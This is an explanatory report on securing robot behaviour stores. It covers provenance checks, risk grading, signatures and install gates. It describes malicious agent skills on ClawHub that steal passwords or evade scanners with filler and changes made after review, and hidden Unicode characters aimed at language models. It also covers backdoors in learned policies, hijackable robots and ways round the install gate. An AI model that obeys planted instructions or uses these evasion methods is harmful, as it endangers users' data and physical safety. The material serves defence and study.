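# Governing downloadable robot behaviours: provenance, physical safety limits and removal

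## What downloadable robot behaviours are and who distributes them

A downloadable robot behaviour, or behaviour package, is a file or bundle of files that gives a robot already in use something new to do, such as dancing, grasping an object or handing one over. The publisher is whoever makes a package and submits it for distribution. A platform is the organisation, along with its software, that lists, stores and distributes packages. An operator is the person or organisation that runs the robots. A package's fleet is all the robots that may carry it.

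Robot makers explain these platforms by comparing them to phone apps. Teaching a humanoid to dance used to take motion-capture equipment and specialist engineers. Now the owner of a robot with a store picks a dance from a list and the robot downloads it. Fleets are now large enough that one faulty package can affect thousands of machines that move near people. The Chinese robot maker AgiBot built its 20,000th robot in September 2026, according to Gasgoo's *AGIBOT Reports Nearly RMB 2 Billion in H1 Revenue* (2026). Hugging Face, best known for hosting open AI models, had sold about 10,000 of its small Reachy Mini robots by May 2026, including those still on their way to buyers, according to Axios' *Hugging Face launches robot app store*.

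### Kinds of package

Packages contain recorded motion, program code, a learned policy or instructions for a language-model agent, and many contain a mixture. A reviewer can learn a lot from reading some of these and almost nothing from reading others.

Recorded motion is the simplest kind of downloadable behaviour. The file is essentially a table of joint positions over time, so a reviewer can plot the whole movement, compute how fast each joint turns and check whether an arm ever leaves its permitted range. But the table contains nothing about the robot's surroundings, and a wide arm swing that is harmless on an empty stage is dangerous in a corridor. The outcome on a two-legged robot also depends on the balance controller and the floor.

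Program code can be almost as open. The sample app in Hugging Face's *Building & Publishing Apps*, the developer documentation for Reachy Mini, sets the robot's head to an angle of 30·sin(2π·0.2·t) degrees, where t is the time in seconds. This makes the head swing 30 degrees to each side once every five seconds, with a top speed of 30 × 2π × 0.2, or about 38 degrees a second. But an app can also use other people's software libraries and send questions to a language model on a remote server, so a reviewer who reads all of the publisher's code still sees only part of what will run. The app also inherits the environment variables of the program that starts it, which are settings that on many computers include passwords.

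A policy is a trained model that turns sensor readings into robot movements. Its file consists mostly of the model's weights, which are numbers, often millions of them or more. A reviewer can see how large the model is, which sensor readings it takes in and what form its commands have, but nobody can tell from the weights what a robot arm will do when a child reaches for a cup before it does. Reviewers have to run the policy in many situations to find out, and their tests cover only the situations that somebody thought of. For the same reason, it is hard to find a backdoor in a policy, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

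An owner may not be able to tell from a store's label which kind of package they are getting. AgiBot's motion platform, LinkCraft, starts from an ordinary video of a person moving, and AgiBot (2025) describes the result as a robot control strategy obtained through imitation learning. A "dance" made this way may well be a policy that has learned to follow a recording while keeping its balance, in which case a reviewer will find weights in the package rather than a table of joint angles.

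Instructions for a language-model agent are text and settings that tell a model already controlling the robot what character to play, which commands to listen for and which tools to use. AgiBot's *LinkSoul User Manual* illustrates the range. In the simplest type of skill, a publisher sets up to ten trigger commands and up to three steps, with at most five alternatives per step, and the robot picks one alternative for each step at random. That allows up to 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 different performances, few enough for a reviewer to watch them all. A more elaborate type combines AI-generated output with calls to outside services, so a reviewer can't watch every possible performance. AgiBot also supports plug-ins through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for a model to call outside tools. A plug-in's entry consists mainly of a web address, a description and examples of when to use it. Whoever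 runs the server at that address can change what the tool does after the review.

The scanner at ClawHub, a store of skills for software agents, flagged one plain-text instruction file because it contained Unicode control characters. A person reading the file may not see such characters, but a language model can receive them as input. The scanner treated them as a sign of possible manipulation and recommended a manual inspection, but the flag does not prove that the file was an attack.

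*AEROS* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for mixed packages. Each package defines what it can do and contains the executable skills, optional models and tools, a list of permissions, and version and dependency information. The robot's software can validate and register a package "without inspecting its internal logic". This makes installation easy to automate, but it also means a package can pass validation without anyone knowing how it will make the robot move.

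### The stores in late 2026

Four platforms show the current range. Judging by the companies' public descriptions and press coverage, none has published a movement test that an upload must pass before other owners can install it.

Unitree, a robot maker in Hangzhou, put its store into public beta in December 2025. Liao (2025), in *China's Unitree Robotics Launches Public Beta Testing of World's First Humanoid Robot*, reported that users could upload their own trained models for dance and martial arts, download other people's, and exchange training datasets. Users can send a chosen behaviour from the cloud to the robot with one click in a phone app. The beta opened with three actions: Funny Actions, Twist Dance and Bruce Lee. On 7 May 2026 Unitree fully opened the store as UniStore, with actions including dancing, boxing and striding, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree opens UniStore platform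 to accelerate humanoid robot app ecosystem*.

CnTechPost mentions compatibility requirements, namely that the robot must be a G1, one of Unitree's humanoids, and must run a minimum system version. Neither Liao nor CnTechPost describes a review of uploads. Unitree may well review them, but operators have no published rule to rely on. After the opening, Humanoid.guide's *Unitree launches humanoid robot motion App Store for robot skills* still listed "clearer governance around skill quality and safety" among the things to wait for.

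Hugging Face documents its rules in far more detail. Its Reachy Mini robot has a moving head and two antennas, and costs between $299 and $449. The store had about 200 apps when it formally launched in May 2026, including a receptionist and a cooking assistant, and Axios reported that anyone can add one. The apps are Python programs hosted on Spaces, Hugging Face's service for small applications. An app appears in the store once its description file carries a particular tag. Hugging Face also supplies a tool that checks the app's structure, metadata and entry points (the places where the robot's software starts it). The tool checks only form, and publishers can skip it because the publishing function described in *Apps*, Hugging Face's reference for programmers, has a "no_check" option.

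A publisher who considers an app ready for general use can ask for it to be added to the official list. Staff from Hugging Face and Pollen Robotics review these requests, according to *Make and publish your Reachy Mini App*. The request should include a short explanation of what the app does, but the guide lists no criteria for the decision. Owners can also install unofficial apps, either with one click or by giving the robot's software the address of a Space.

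AgiBot opened LinkCraft as a public beta in October 2025, for its X2 humanoid. The company supplied more than 180 action sets, and users can add their own, made from video or audio. AgiBot promised that these creations would be "instantly accessible to others on the platform", which leaves little time for human review. LinkCraft is now part of a larger system. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Officially Launches AIMA Full-Stack Ecosystem and Initiates "Yuansheng" Ecosystem Plan* (2026) lists it beside LinkSoul, which handles conversation and character, and Genie Studio, where developers train robots on practical tasks. The LinkSoul manual describes automatic screening of the text in a robot's knowledge base and of the face photographs that users upload so that a robot can recognise people, but this screening does not check whether a movement is safe.

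LimX Dynamics, in Shenzhen, launched its Skill Store on 30 November 2026. Users can obtain and upload skills there, according to 智东西's Chinese launch report, *逐际动力最新发布技能商城，5分钟就能教会机器人新动作* (2026). The company's tools for making skills support its humanoids Oli and Luna and several versions of its modular robot TRON 2. LimX is the only one of the four whose launch coverage mentions verification as a condition of listing. 快科技 reports in *机器人也能像手机一样装技能！逐际动力人形机器人现场学会取水递水* (2026) that a skill can go on sale once its developer has finished it and it has passed verification, and that the store can then send it to many robots. The report does not identify who verifies the skill or against what standard. If the developer does it alone, the condition adds little to what the other stores require.

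### An invented example: "cup-handover"

A hypothetical package called "cup-handover" is a learned policy that a humanoid uses to fetch a cup and hand it to a person. If a fleet of 1,000 humanoids each performed the handover twice an hour, round the clock, there would be 48,000 handovers a day. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 handovers would then occur about five times a day.

Of the 1,000 robots, 900 contact the platform every hour. The other 100 work in places with poor connections and contact it once a week. Between weekly contacts, these 100 robots perform 33,600 handovers, regardless of what the platform has learned about the package in the meantime.

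The task is realistic. At the LimX launch, an Oli robot fetched water and handed it over about a minute after the skill was purchased, according to 金融界's *让飞轮转起来！逐际动力LIMX DAY 2026发布技能商城、技能工坊与X-World生态基金* (2026). The working hours are ahead of current practice. LimX's founder, Zhang Wei, said at the same event that humanoids still need human minders, as Gasgoo's *LimX Dynamics' Zhang Wei* (2026) reported, and most deployments are for demonstrations, greeting guests and simple transport.

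### Hashes, keys and signatures

A hash function helps a robot that downloads cup-handover check whether it has received the right file. The function takes a file of any length and computes a short number of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight in the policy alters about half of the bits. Different files with the same hash must exist, because there are more possible files than hashes, but a good hash function makes it infeasible to find two. If the hash the robot computes matches the one on the platform, the file has arrived intact. But an attacker who can replace the file on the platform can probably replace the hash too.

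A key pair consists of two linked numbers, a private key that the publisher keeps secret and a public key that the publisher gives to anyone who wants it. In Ed25519, a widely used scheme, the private key yields a large secret number a. The public key is A = aB, where B is a fixed point on a particular curve and aB means B added to itself a times, under a special rule for adding points. A computer can calculate A from a in well under a second, but no ordinary computer can work out a from A. A key pair carries no name, so anyone can create one in a moment and claim that it belongs to Unitree.

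A digital signature is a code, made with a private key, that shows who approved a file and that the file has not changed since. To sign a package M with Ed25519, the publisher's computer generates a one-time secret number r and calculates R = rB. It then computes h, a hash of R, A and M together, and finally S = r + h·a, keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed large number. The signature is the pair (R, S), 64 bytes in all. The robot has M, A, R and S, but not the secret numbers r and a. It recomputes h and checks that S·B = R + h·A, which holds for a genuine signature because S·B = rB + h·aB. If one byte of the package has changed, h will be different and the check will fail. Without the secret number a, nobody can feasibly produce an S that passes. The signature identifies only the holder of a key, so the robot still needs a reason to connect that key with a particular company.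 A valid signature also doesn't show that a file is safe, since a publisher can sign a policy that makes a robot spill hot tea on people.

### From publisher to motor

The publisher of cup-handover trains the policy and writes a manifest, a machine-readable statement of what the package needs and which robots it supports. It then signs and uploads the package. The publisher controls everything up to this point, including how much to reveal about the training.

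The platform then decides whether to list the package and which version to deliver when a robot requests the latest one. It can also test the package and add its own signature. Some platforms leave much of this to the publisher. On the Reachy Mini store, a publisher releases a new version by uploading changed code to the app's Space, and a robot that updates the app reinstalls it from the Space's current code.

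The next step is the install gate, a check on the robot or its local server that accepts or refuses a package before installation. On a phone, the company behind the store usually controls this check. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) argues that robot operators should control it, since they work under different regulations and some keep their robots off the internet. In the proposed design, each site has a local server with a folder of public keys that the operator trusts. The signature of cup-handover arrives in a separate file with the signer's public key. The server verifies the signature and then looks for the key in its folder, without contacting anyone over the network. One site can therefore accept a package that another refuses. The prototype has 80 software tests, but they don't measure how well a small staff would keep the folder up to date.

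While the package is running, its commands should go through a safety layer, which is separate software or hardware that checks or limits each movement command. The robot maker normally builds this layer, and the operator may be able to tighten its limits. In AEROS, the runtime (the software that executes the skills) applies such rules independently of the package, so the same package can run under different limits at different sites. Qin and colleagues tested the idea mainly on a simulated robot arm, where the rules blocked every invalid action. They correctly call this result deterministic "by construction", because the layer stops whatever its rules describe. It does not stop a command that no rule covers, which could include one that squeezes a person's fingers against a cup.

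According to 智东西, the bottom layer of LimX's control system handles balance and stable movement, while the layers above it reason and choose actions. A balance controller alone does not protect people, because a robot can stay balanced while pushing somebody over.

In the last step, the motor drives turn each command into electric current. The drive manufacturer or the robot maker sets limits on current and temperature, mostly to protect the hardware. Unitree and LimX each build the robot and run the store, so an operator who buys from either one depends on a single company for most of the path from the upload to the motors, unless that company lets the operator add its own check.

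## Listing the dangers and grading packages by risk

A robot running cup-handover might injure somebody, or send video of their kitchen to a stranger, for any of four reasons. Separating these reasons helps because a check that catches one often misses the others.

If the publisher is malicious, a harmful package will have a valid signature, so the platform has to find out who the publisher is or detect what the package does.

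An honest publisher can also lose control of a signing key or of the build system, the computers that turn source code into a finished package. Attackers can then ship harmful versions under a name that operators already trust, as they did with SolarWinds' network software in 2020. In a smaller case that became known in November 2026, an attacker used a stolen access token to put malware into 20 real developers' code repositories, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026).

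Even without an attacker, a sound package can be dangerous on the wrong robot or in the wrong place. If cup-handover learned its movements on one humanoid, a robot with a longer forearm will bring the cup closer to the person's face. An operator might also move a robot from an office to a nursery, where the people reaching for the cup are children about a metre tall. In both cases the package will correctly pass signature checks and malware scans, because nothing is wrong with the file.

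Finally, the robot itself may have a weakness that lets an attacker take control without touching any package. The attacker could then control the robot even if cup-handover passed every check.

Real cases can mix these. An honest publisher who trains on data somebody else poisoned will unknowingly distribute a harmful policy.

### Malicious skills at ClawHub

The nearest large precedent for malicious publishers comes from software agents. OpenClaw is an agent that runs on a person's own computer, where it can read files and run commands. Its store, ClawHub, offers skills, which are folders of written instructions, often with some code.

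The security company Koi audited every skill in the store in early 2026. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) lists 341 of the 2,857 skills (12%) as malicious. An OpenClaw agent worked on the audit with the researcher Oren Yomtov, who validated every finding. Of the 341 skills, 335 appeared to belong to a single campaign. A typical one looked like a wallet tracker or a video summariser and came with professional documentation and instructions to install an extra program first. That program stole passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

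Koi kept scanning as the store grew, and by 16 February it had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. A third figure, 1,184, comes from a separate, earlier count in Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc* (2026), a report by a Chinese security company's emergency response team with data up to 5 February. Antiy CERT counted malicious packages in ClawHub's upload history, including those the store had already taken down.

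Antiy CERT probably also counted several versions of the same skill. It attributes 677 packages to the busiest account, hightower6eu, and 390 to the next. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 354 and 198 malicious skills from the same two accounts, which works out to nearly two packages per skill. Antiy CERT's own timeline also lists 354 skills released by hightower6eu on 31 January. If Antiy CERT did count versions separately, Koi's numbers better reflect how many malicious listings a user could have come across, and Antiy CERT's better reflect how much the attackers uploaded.

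Zhao and colleagues used a much larger snapshot of 66,157 skills, taken on 20 April. Their scanner flagged 2,473. They ran the flagged skills in isolated environments, reviewed the evidence by hand and confirmed 627 as malicious, just under 1% of the store. This is a minimum, since they did not review skills the scanner missed. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed even fewer, 76, because its researchers did not have time to review everything their detectors had flagged.

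All of these malicious skills came from very few accounts. The two busiest published 88% of the ones that Zhao and colleagues confirmed, and 90% of Antiy CERT's packages. But ClawHub could hardly have identified them beforehand. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that a publisher needed only an instruction file and an account at least a week old, with no verified identity, so the twelve accounts behind the 1,184 packages looked like any other newcomers. Their pace did stand out, because few honest publishers release 354 skills in a day. A robot store could therefore cap uploads from new accounts with little effect on honest publishers. An attacker could get around the cap by opening more accounts, which is one reason to verify identities as well.

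ClawHub at first removed skills manually. It also added a rule that hid any skill reported by three different users. On 5 February, Antiy CERT found that 60 malicious packages from one account were still available, with 14,285 downloads in total. Zhao and colleagues found 354 skills by hightower6eu in their April snapshot, so some of the early removals may only have hidden skills from search. When the researchers checked again on 15 July, everything from the two busiest accounts was gone. Only 23 of the 627 malicious skills were still identifiable in the registry, and all 23 carried a warning label.

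In the meantime ClawHub had begun to scan every skill automatically. It computes a hash of the whole package and looks it up in VirusTotal, a service that collects information on known malware. If there is no earlier verdict, a language model analyses the contents. ClawHub blocks downloads of anything judged malicious and re-scans active skills daily. OpenClaw told users that this was "not a silver bullet", and Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, examined the store between February and May and found five harmful skills that the scanners had not blocked. One contained 22 MB of filler, which can help a skill avoid scanning because many scanners skip very large files. Another fetched its financial recommendations from the publisher's server each time it ran, so the publisher could change them after the review. The same is possible with AgiBot's plug-ins. OpenClaw deleted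 all five skills and banned the accounts behind them.

Scanners also disagree. According to *After the Party* (2026), ClawHub's three scanners gave conflicting results for 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all of them covered, or 38%. Scanners also raise false alarms. On a test set in which half the skills were malicious, about 80% of the alarms from the scanner built by Zhao and colleagues were correct. In the real store, where malicious skills were rare, Zhao and colleagues could confirm only 25% of its alarms. A platform that relies on scanning therefore needs people to review the alarms.

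Robot stores are still small enough for people to do more than that. Koi concluded that manual review can't keep up once a store has more than 2,000 skills, and the Reachy Mini store had about 200 apps in May 2026. Staff would have to review each new version, though. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who cloned skills and added malicious code later.

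Removing a package from the store leaves other copies in place. In the November campaign, the attacker's original account no longer existed, but 487 public repositories still contained the malware.

It is hard to say how much of this will carry over to robots. The ClawHub attackers mostly wanted money, and their malware stole data but caused no physical movement. A robot dance package could steal data in the same way if it can read stored passwords or a camera, and the attacker would want the dance to work perfectly so that the owner suspects nothing. I expect attackers to try this before they try to injure people, because theft pays better and owners are less likely to notice it.

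### Weaknesses in the robots themselves

Most of the public evidence on robots concerns flaws in the machines. In 2018 the security firm IOActive infected two SoftBank humanoids, NAO and Pepper, with demonstration ransomware, which is software that disables a machine until its owner pays. The ransomware disrupted the robots' operation and disabled their factory reset, according to IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026). An infected robot may therefore fail to carry out a command to remove a bad package. IOActive does not mention a fix.

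More recent products have been no more secure. In 2026 IOActive and Alias Robotics used an AI agent to examine a robot lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window-cleaning robot, and found 38 vulnerabilities, 16 of them critical. All three machines had important functions that anyone could reach without logging in. The lawnmowers shared a single set of credentials, so control of one led to control of 267.

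Researchers revealed in 2025 that Unitree's Go1, a four-legged robot, came with an undocumented remote access service. According to Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI*, outsiders could locate robots around the world, watch live camera feeds, and take full control if the owner had not changed the default password. Unitree cancelled the access token behind the service two days after the researchers reported it. The public notice of the flaw, *CVE-2025-2894*, still advises concerned owners to disable the robot's end of the connection. In Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), Unitree said that it had shut the service down completely, that hackers had illegally obtained its management key, and that newer models were unaffected.

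The newer models had a different flaw, in the Bluetooth set-up of the Go2, B2, G1 and H1, which the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed on 20 September 2025 (IEEE Spectrum, *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, 2025). An attacker within radio range could take over a robot completely, and that robot could then infect others nearby. Nine days later Unitree said that it had fixed most of the problems and would soon release an update, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025). Operators can check their robots against *CVE-2025-35027*, a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, that lists affected versions, including H1 firmware up to 1.4.4 and B2 firmware up to 1.1.8. A higher version number is a good sign, but some of the problems may remain.

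Another Unitree flaw could affect package checks. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US vulnerability database, describes a weakness in the encryption of firmware updates that could let an unauthorised person alter an update and still have the robot accept it. The flaw appeared to affect every product Unitree was selling on 26 February 2026, ten weeks before the company fully opened UniStore. If the install gate and the safety layer are part of the robot's firmware, anyone who can alter it can remove both. Operators should ask Unitree for the version that fixes the flaw before they rely on either.

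A robot's own software can also leak data, regardless of what its packages do. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that a Unitree humanoid sent sensor readings and information about its state to outside servers without the user's explicit consent. Denying the cup-handover package access to the network would not have stopped this. Unitree is not the only maker with problems. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) found "stark security unevenness" across the makers of four-legged robots.

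### Has a downloaded package injured anyone?

Neither IOActive nor Recorded Future names an injury caused by a downloaded robot package. IOActive cites the death of a woman at a car-parts plant in Alabama after an industrial robot restarted while she was there, but no downloaded package or attacker was involved. Recorded Future says a hijacked robot could injure someone in the next decade.

This is weak evidence of safety. Robot stores are only about a year old, and most humanoids still work with someone supervising nearby. Someone reporting an accident might also record that a robot fell on somebody but not which package was running.

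### Grading a package

With so few accidents to learn from, a platform has to grade packages by the harm they could do. The usual severity scale for software security flaws, CVSS, leaves out physical danger, so in 2018 IOActive helped to develop a robot version, RVSS, which adds safety impact, the robot's surroundings and effects on other physical systems. RVSS scores flaws, but the same factors apply to packages.

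The scheme below is an illustration. It is not a standard, and its cut-offs are matters of judgement. It gives each package four scores:

- Force and speed (F): 0 if the robot is too light and weak to hurt anyone, 1 if it could cause a bruise, 2 if it could cause a serious injury.
- Nearness (N): 0 if people cannot get within reach, 1 if they might stray into reach, 2 if the robot works within reach of them.
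- Autonomy (A): 0 if a reviewer can see every movement in advance, 1 if the package chooses movements from sensor readings or a model's output.
- Data access (D): 0 if the package can reach neither a network nor private data such as camera images and passwords, 1 if it can reach one of these, 2 if it can reach both.

Speed strongly affects the energy of a moving arm, which is ½mv². An arm with a moving mass of 3 kg carries about 0.4 joules at half a metre per second and 6 joules at two metres per second, so four times the speed gives sixteen times the energy.

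The grade is min(F, N) + A or D, whichever is larger. The formula takes the smaller of F and N because a robot needs both force and a person within reach to injure somebody. Autonomy (A) adds a point because tests cover less of what an autonomous package might do. Data access (D) counts separately because a package can steal video while the robot stands still.

A recorded dance by a humanoid on a marked-off stage, with no data access, scores 2 for force (F), 1 for nearness (N) and 0 for both autonomy (A) and data (D), which makes it grade 1. In a busy corridor, nearness and the grade both rise to 2. If the dance is a learned policy rather than a recording, it gains another point in either place. Cup-handover scores 2 for force, 2 for nearness and 1 for autonomy, which makes it grade 3. Limiting the arm's speed would make the handover safer but would not lower its force score, because a humanoid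 can still fall on the person it is serving.

| Grade | Example | Checks, in addition to those in the rows above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Recorded nod on a small desktop robot, with no data access | Valid signature from a trusted key; manifest matches the robot |
| 1 | Recorded dance on a marked-off stage | Plot of joint positions and speeds; one full run with nobody in reach |
| 2 | The same dance in a busy corridor; a receptionist app with a camera and network access | Provenance record; human review of each version; trial at the site; network access only to listed addresses; a log of what ran |
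| 3 | Cup-handover | Repeated tests on each robot model, including interruptions; force and speed limits outside the package; staged release; a rehearsed way to withdraw it |

A package's low risk grade does not make up for a flaw that lets a stranger take over the robot. An operator who knows of such a flaw should fix it, or keep the robot away from people, before installing anything.

The platform can work out most of the scores, but only the operator knows how close people will be, so the final grade applies to a package at a particular site. Both should base their scores on what the robot would allow the package to do rather than copy them from the manifest, because a malicious publisher will declare whatever gets the lowest grade. A Reachy Mini app can inherit passwords and reach the network, so unless the operator blocks that access, it should score 2 for data access even if its publisher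 says it only moves the antennas.

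## Checking who published a package and that it is unaltered

ClawHub let anyone with a week-old account publish. A robot store can ask for much more, and Google's new identity checks for Android developers show what is practical at scale. Developers must give a legal name, address, email address and phone number, and possibly a government identity document, according to Digital Watch's *Google to require developer identity checks for sideloaded Android apps*. The rules took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, starting with seven app stores. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that they will expand worldwide from January 2027.

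*Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026) describes two exceptions. Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 20 devices without paying a fee or showing an identity document. Experienced users can still install apps from unverified developers after completing extra steps, which Google designed partly to protect people under pressure from a scammer.

A robot store could copy the first exception. A hobbyist could then anonymously share a recorded nod with 20 desktop robots, while the publisher of a grade 3 package such as cup-handover would have to prove their identity.

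Identity checks make it harder for a banned publisher to return under a new name, and they give an injured person somebody to hold responsible. They don't show whether a package is safe.

### What identity checks miss

The UK National Cyber Security Centre's 2022 *Threat report on application stores* lists five ways attackers get malware past a store's checks. They can republish somebody else's app with malicious code added, put the code in an update, compromise a software kit that many developers build into their apps, buy a popular app from its developer, or infect the tools that developers use. An identity check helps mainly against republished apps, because in the other four cases the malware can arrive through an account that has already passed the check.

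A store should repeat the identity check when a package changes owner. The NCSC warns that some stores may check updates less rigorously than first versions.

In 2021, researchers found that they could publish an Alexa skill, an app for Amazon's voice assistant, under the name of a well-known company and change its code after Amazon had approved it. They altered a trip planner so that it asked users for their phone numbers. A robot store should confirm that a publisher calling itself Unitree really is Unitree, for example by contacting the company through its own website.

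### Open and curated stores

In a curated store, staff approve a package before other people can install it. In an open store, anyone can publish, and staff remove bad packages afterwards.

NCSC considers third-party phone stores riskier than official ones because their vetting appears weaker. Its evidence is case studies rather than infection rates, and several of the cases come from official stores. In 2015, Chinese developers downloaded Apple's development tool from an unofficial source because the official download was slow. The unofficial copy added malicious code to their apps, which then entered Apple's App Store. These cases show that vetting doesn't stop all malware, but they don't show how much it stops.

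Some curated stores also let people bypass their review. Fitbit reviewed apps for its public gallery by hand but let developers share unreviewed ones through a private link. In 2020, a researcher used this option to get Fitbit's own site to host an app that could spy on its users. Fitbit responded by adding a warning. Hugging Face likewise lets people share unofficial Reachy Mini apps.

The case for open stores is partly about users' freedom to install what they want and partly about who controls what can be installed. Keverenge (2026), in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*, writes that being able to install anything from anywhere has always set Android apart from the iPhone. Udinmwen (2026), in *Russia is preparing for a possible restriction that Google has not announced*, reports that Russia has begun preparing in case Google's checks make Russian apps harder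 to install. A robot operator could face the same problem if the store and the publisher are in countries that fall out.

The freedom argument is weaker for robots than for phones, because a robot may injure someone who did not choose the package. A reasonable compromise is to let anyone publish packages of grades 0 and 1 and have staff approve the rest. Each site can then apply a stricter rule.

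### The install gate, step by step

*Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* describes such a rule in detail. The publisher uploads the package as an archive, together with a small signature file. This file contains the archive's hash, the signature, the signer's public key, the date and, optionally, the signer's name. When someone asks to install the package, the site's local server does the following:

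1. It reads the archive into memory, computes the SHA-256 hash and compares it with the one in the signature file.
2. It verifies the signature on that hash, using the public key in the signature file.
3. It looks for the same public key in the operator's own folder of trusted keys.
4. If every check succeeds, it installs the copy already in memory, so that nobody can swap the file between the check and the installation.

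The acceptance rule is

accept(σ, m, pk, T) = Verify(pk, SHA256(m), σ) ∧ pk ∈ T

where m is the archive, σ the signature, pk the signer's public key and T the set of keys in the folder. The symbol ∧ means "and". The first half alone would be useless, because attackers could sign with keys of their own.

The researchers tested the rule with five packages and three sites. Publisher A signed packages 1, 2 and 3, publisher B signed package 4, and publisher C signed package 5. Site 1 trusts A and B, so it accepts packages 1 to 4. Site 2 trusts A and C, so it accepts every package except 4. Site 3 trusts only C, so it accepts only package 5. A hospital could use the rule to accept packages only from publishers that its medical regulator has cleared, while a warehouse using the same store could trust its own contractor.

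The rule applies only in strict mode, which the operator must switch on. By default, the server warns about packages that are unsigned or have an unknown signer, then installs them. It refuses altered packages in every mode, but in the default mode an attacker can get around this by deleting the signature file, so that the server treats the package as unsigned.

Even in strict mode, the operator has to put the right key in the folder. If the key comes from the same store as the package, an attacker who controls the store can replace both. The operator should get or check the key another way, for example by asking the publisher to read out its hash over the phone. The signer's name in the signature file doesn't help, because the signature covers only the archive and anyone can edit the name.

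A site also cannot trust a publisher for only some kinds of behaviour. If it trusts a publisher for recorded dances, it will accept the same publisher's cup-handover. A setting for the highest grade accepted from each key could prevent this, but the prototype does not have one.

The gate runs only at installation, so somebody who can edit the installed files later could, for example, raise the arm's speed. *A Cryptography-Powered Infrastructure to Ensure the Integrity of Robot Workflows* (2021) describes a robot that has a program's signature verified before every run. A separate service signs each approved program along with its settings. The researchers tried this on a mobile robot with an arm and found no significant delay. Their robot had to contact the signing service for each check, but storing certificates on the robot would remove that need.

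### Attacks on the gate

The researchers behind the federated design ran 1,000 trials of each type of attack, with the gate in strict mode:

| Attack | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Package signed with a key the operator doesn't trust | 100% |
| Package altered after signing | 100% |
| Forged signature in a trusted publisher's name | 100% |
| Package from a publisher whose key the operator has removed | 100% |
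| Old, vulnerable version, with a minimum version set | 96.6% |
| Old, vulnerable version, with no minimum set | 0% |

The four perfect scores follow from the design, so more trials would give the same result unless the software had a bug. The folder doesn't contain unknown keys or keys that the operator has removed, so looking them up always fails. Altered archives fail the hash check, and forgeries fail the signature check.

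The trials are therefore a good test of the software, but they don't show how often an attack would succeed at a real site. A real attacker would try to steal a trusted private key or add a key to the folder, and the gate would accept packages signed with either. The test with a removed key also didn't include the slow step of removing the key from every server.

The last two rows concern a downgrade attack. Suppose version 1.3 of cup-handover sometimes lets go of the cup too early and version 1.4 fixes this. An attacker who offers version 1.3 to a robot doesn't need to forge anything, because the publisher signed it. The gate rejects it only if the operator has set a minimum version, and the prototype has none by default.

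Even when a minimum version was set, 34 old versions got through. Each had a version number with unusual spacing or a test-release suffix, which the software compared incorrectly. The researchers consider this easy to fix. Until they fix it, operators shouldn't read 96.6% as the chance of stopping an attack, because attackers can choose which old version to use, and one that gets through once will get through every time.

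*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), a proposal for software agents, avoids the comparison problem by numbering versions with whole numbers that only go up. An agent that has seen version 14 refuses version 13. But a robot that has been offline since version 12 would accept 13, because it has not seen 14. An operator who wants to go back to an older version would need the publisher to reissue it under a higher number.

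### Sigstore and public logs

In the federated design, each publisher has to protect a private key for years. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes how Sigstore, a signing service widely used for open-source software, avoids long-lived keys. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as one at the code-hosting site GitHub, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a short-lived certificate that links a temporary key to that account. The publisher signs the package with the temporary key, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log. An attacker has to take over the account because there is no long-lived key to steal.

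In a public log, or transparency log, the operator can add entries but nobody can secretly remove them. The log's software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. Changing any entry would change the final hash. Proving that an entry is in a log of a million takes only about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

A log doesn't stop anyone from signing malware. It lets publishers discover signatures that somebody else has made in their name, provided they look.

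Logs also help after a signing key is stolen. *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (2025) treats everything signed with a stolen key as malicious. This is safe but wasteful, since most of those packages may be genuine. With a log, an operator can see which signatures existed before the theft and keep using those packages. The date in the federated design's signature file can't show this, because a thief can write any date there.

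### Do robots need a different system?

*Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* argues that central certificate authorities suit cloud software but not robots, because regulations differ, some sites have no internet access, one or two engineers often look after dozens of robots, and a bad installation can injure people.

Sigstore can verify packages offline, so the argument about internet access is wrong as it stands. A comparison in the paper says Sigstore does not work offline, but the researchers' own benchmark ran its offline verification 1,000 times. GitHub also publishes instructions for verifying offline. Someone with an internet connection downloads the package, its signature bundle and a file of Sigstore's public keys, and carries them to the offline site. According to Sigstore, verifying a bundle also checks the proof that the signature is in the log.

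GitHub warns that an offline site will not learn about keys revoked since it last fetched the file. Some suppliers' offline checks are also weaker. For example, the instructions from Chainguard, which supplies software images, skip the log. But a local folder of keys has the same problem with revoked keys, because an offline operator won't learn that a publisher's key has been stolen until somebody tells them.

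Sites using Sigstore can each decide whom to trust, although the paper also says they can't. The person verifying a signature names the account they expect, so a hospital and a warehouse can expect different ones. Sigstore's *Verifying Signatures* explains how operators can replace the central authority with their own.

In the benchmark, the researchers also included TUF, a framework for securing software updates:

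| System | Median time per check | Storage per publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Local list of keys | 204 microseconds | 511 bytes |
| Sigstore, offline | 860 microseconds | 3,879 bytes |
| TUF, offline | 28 microseconds | 5,151 bytes |

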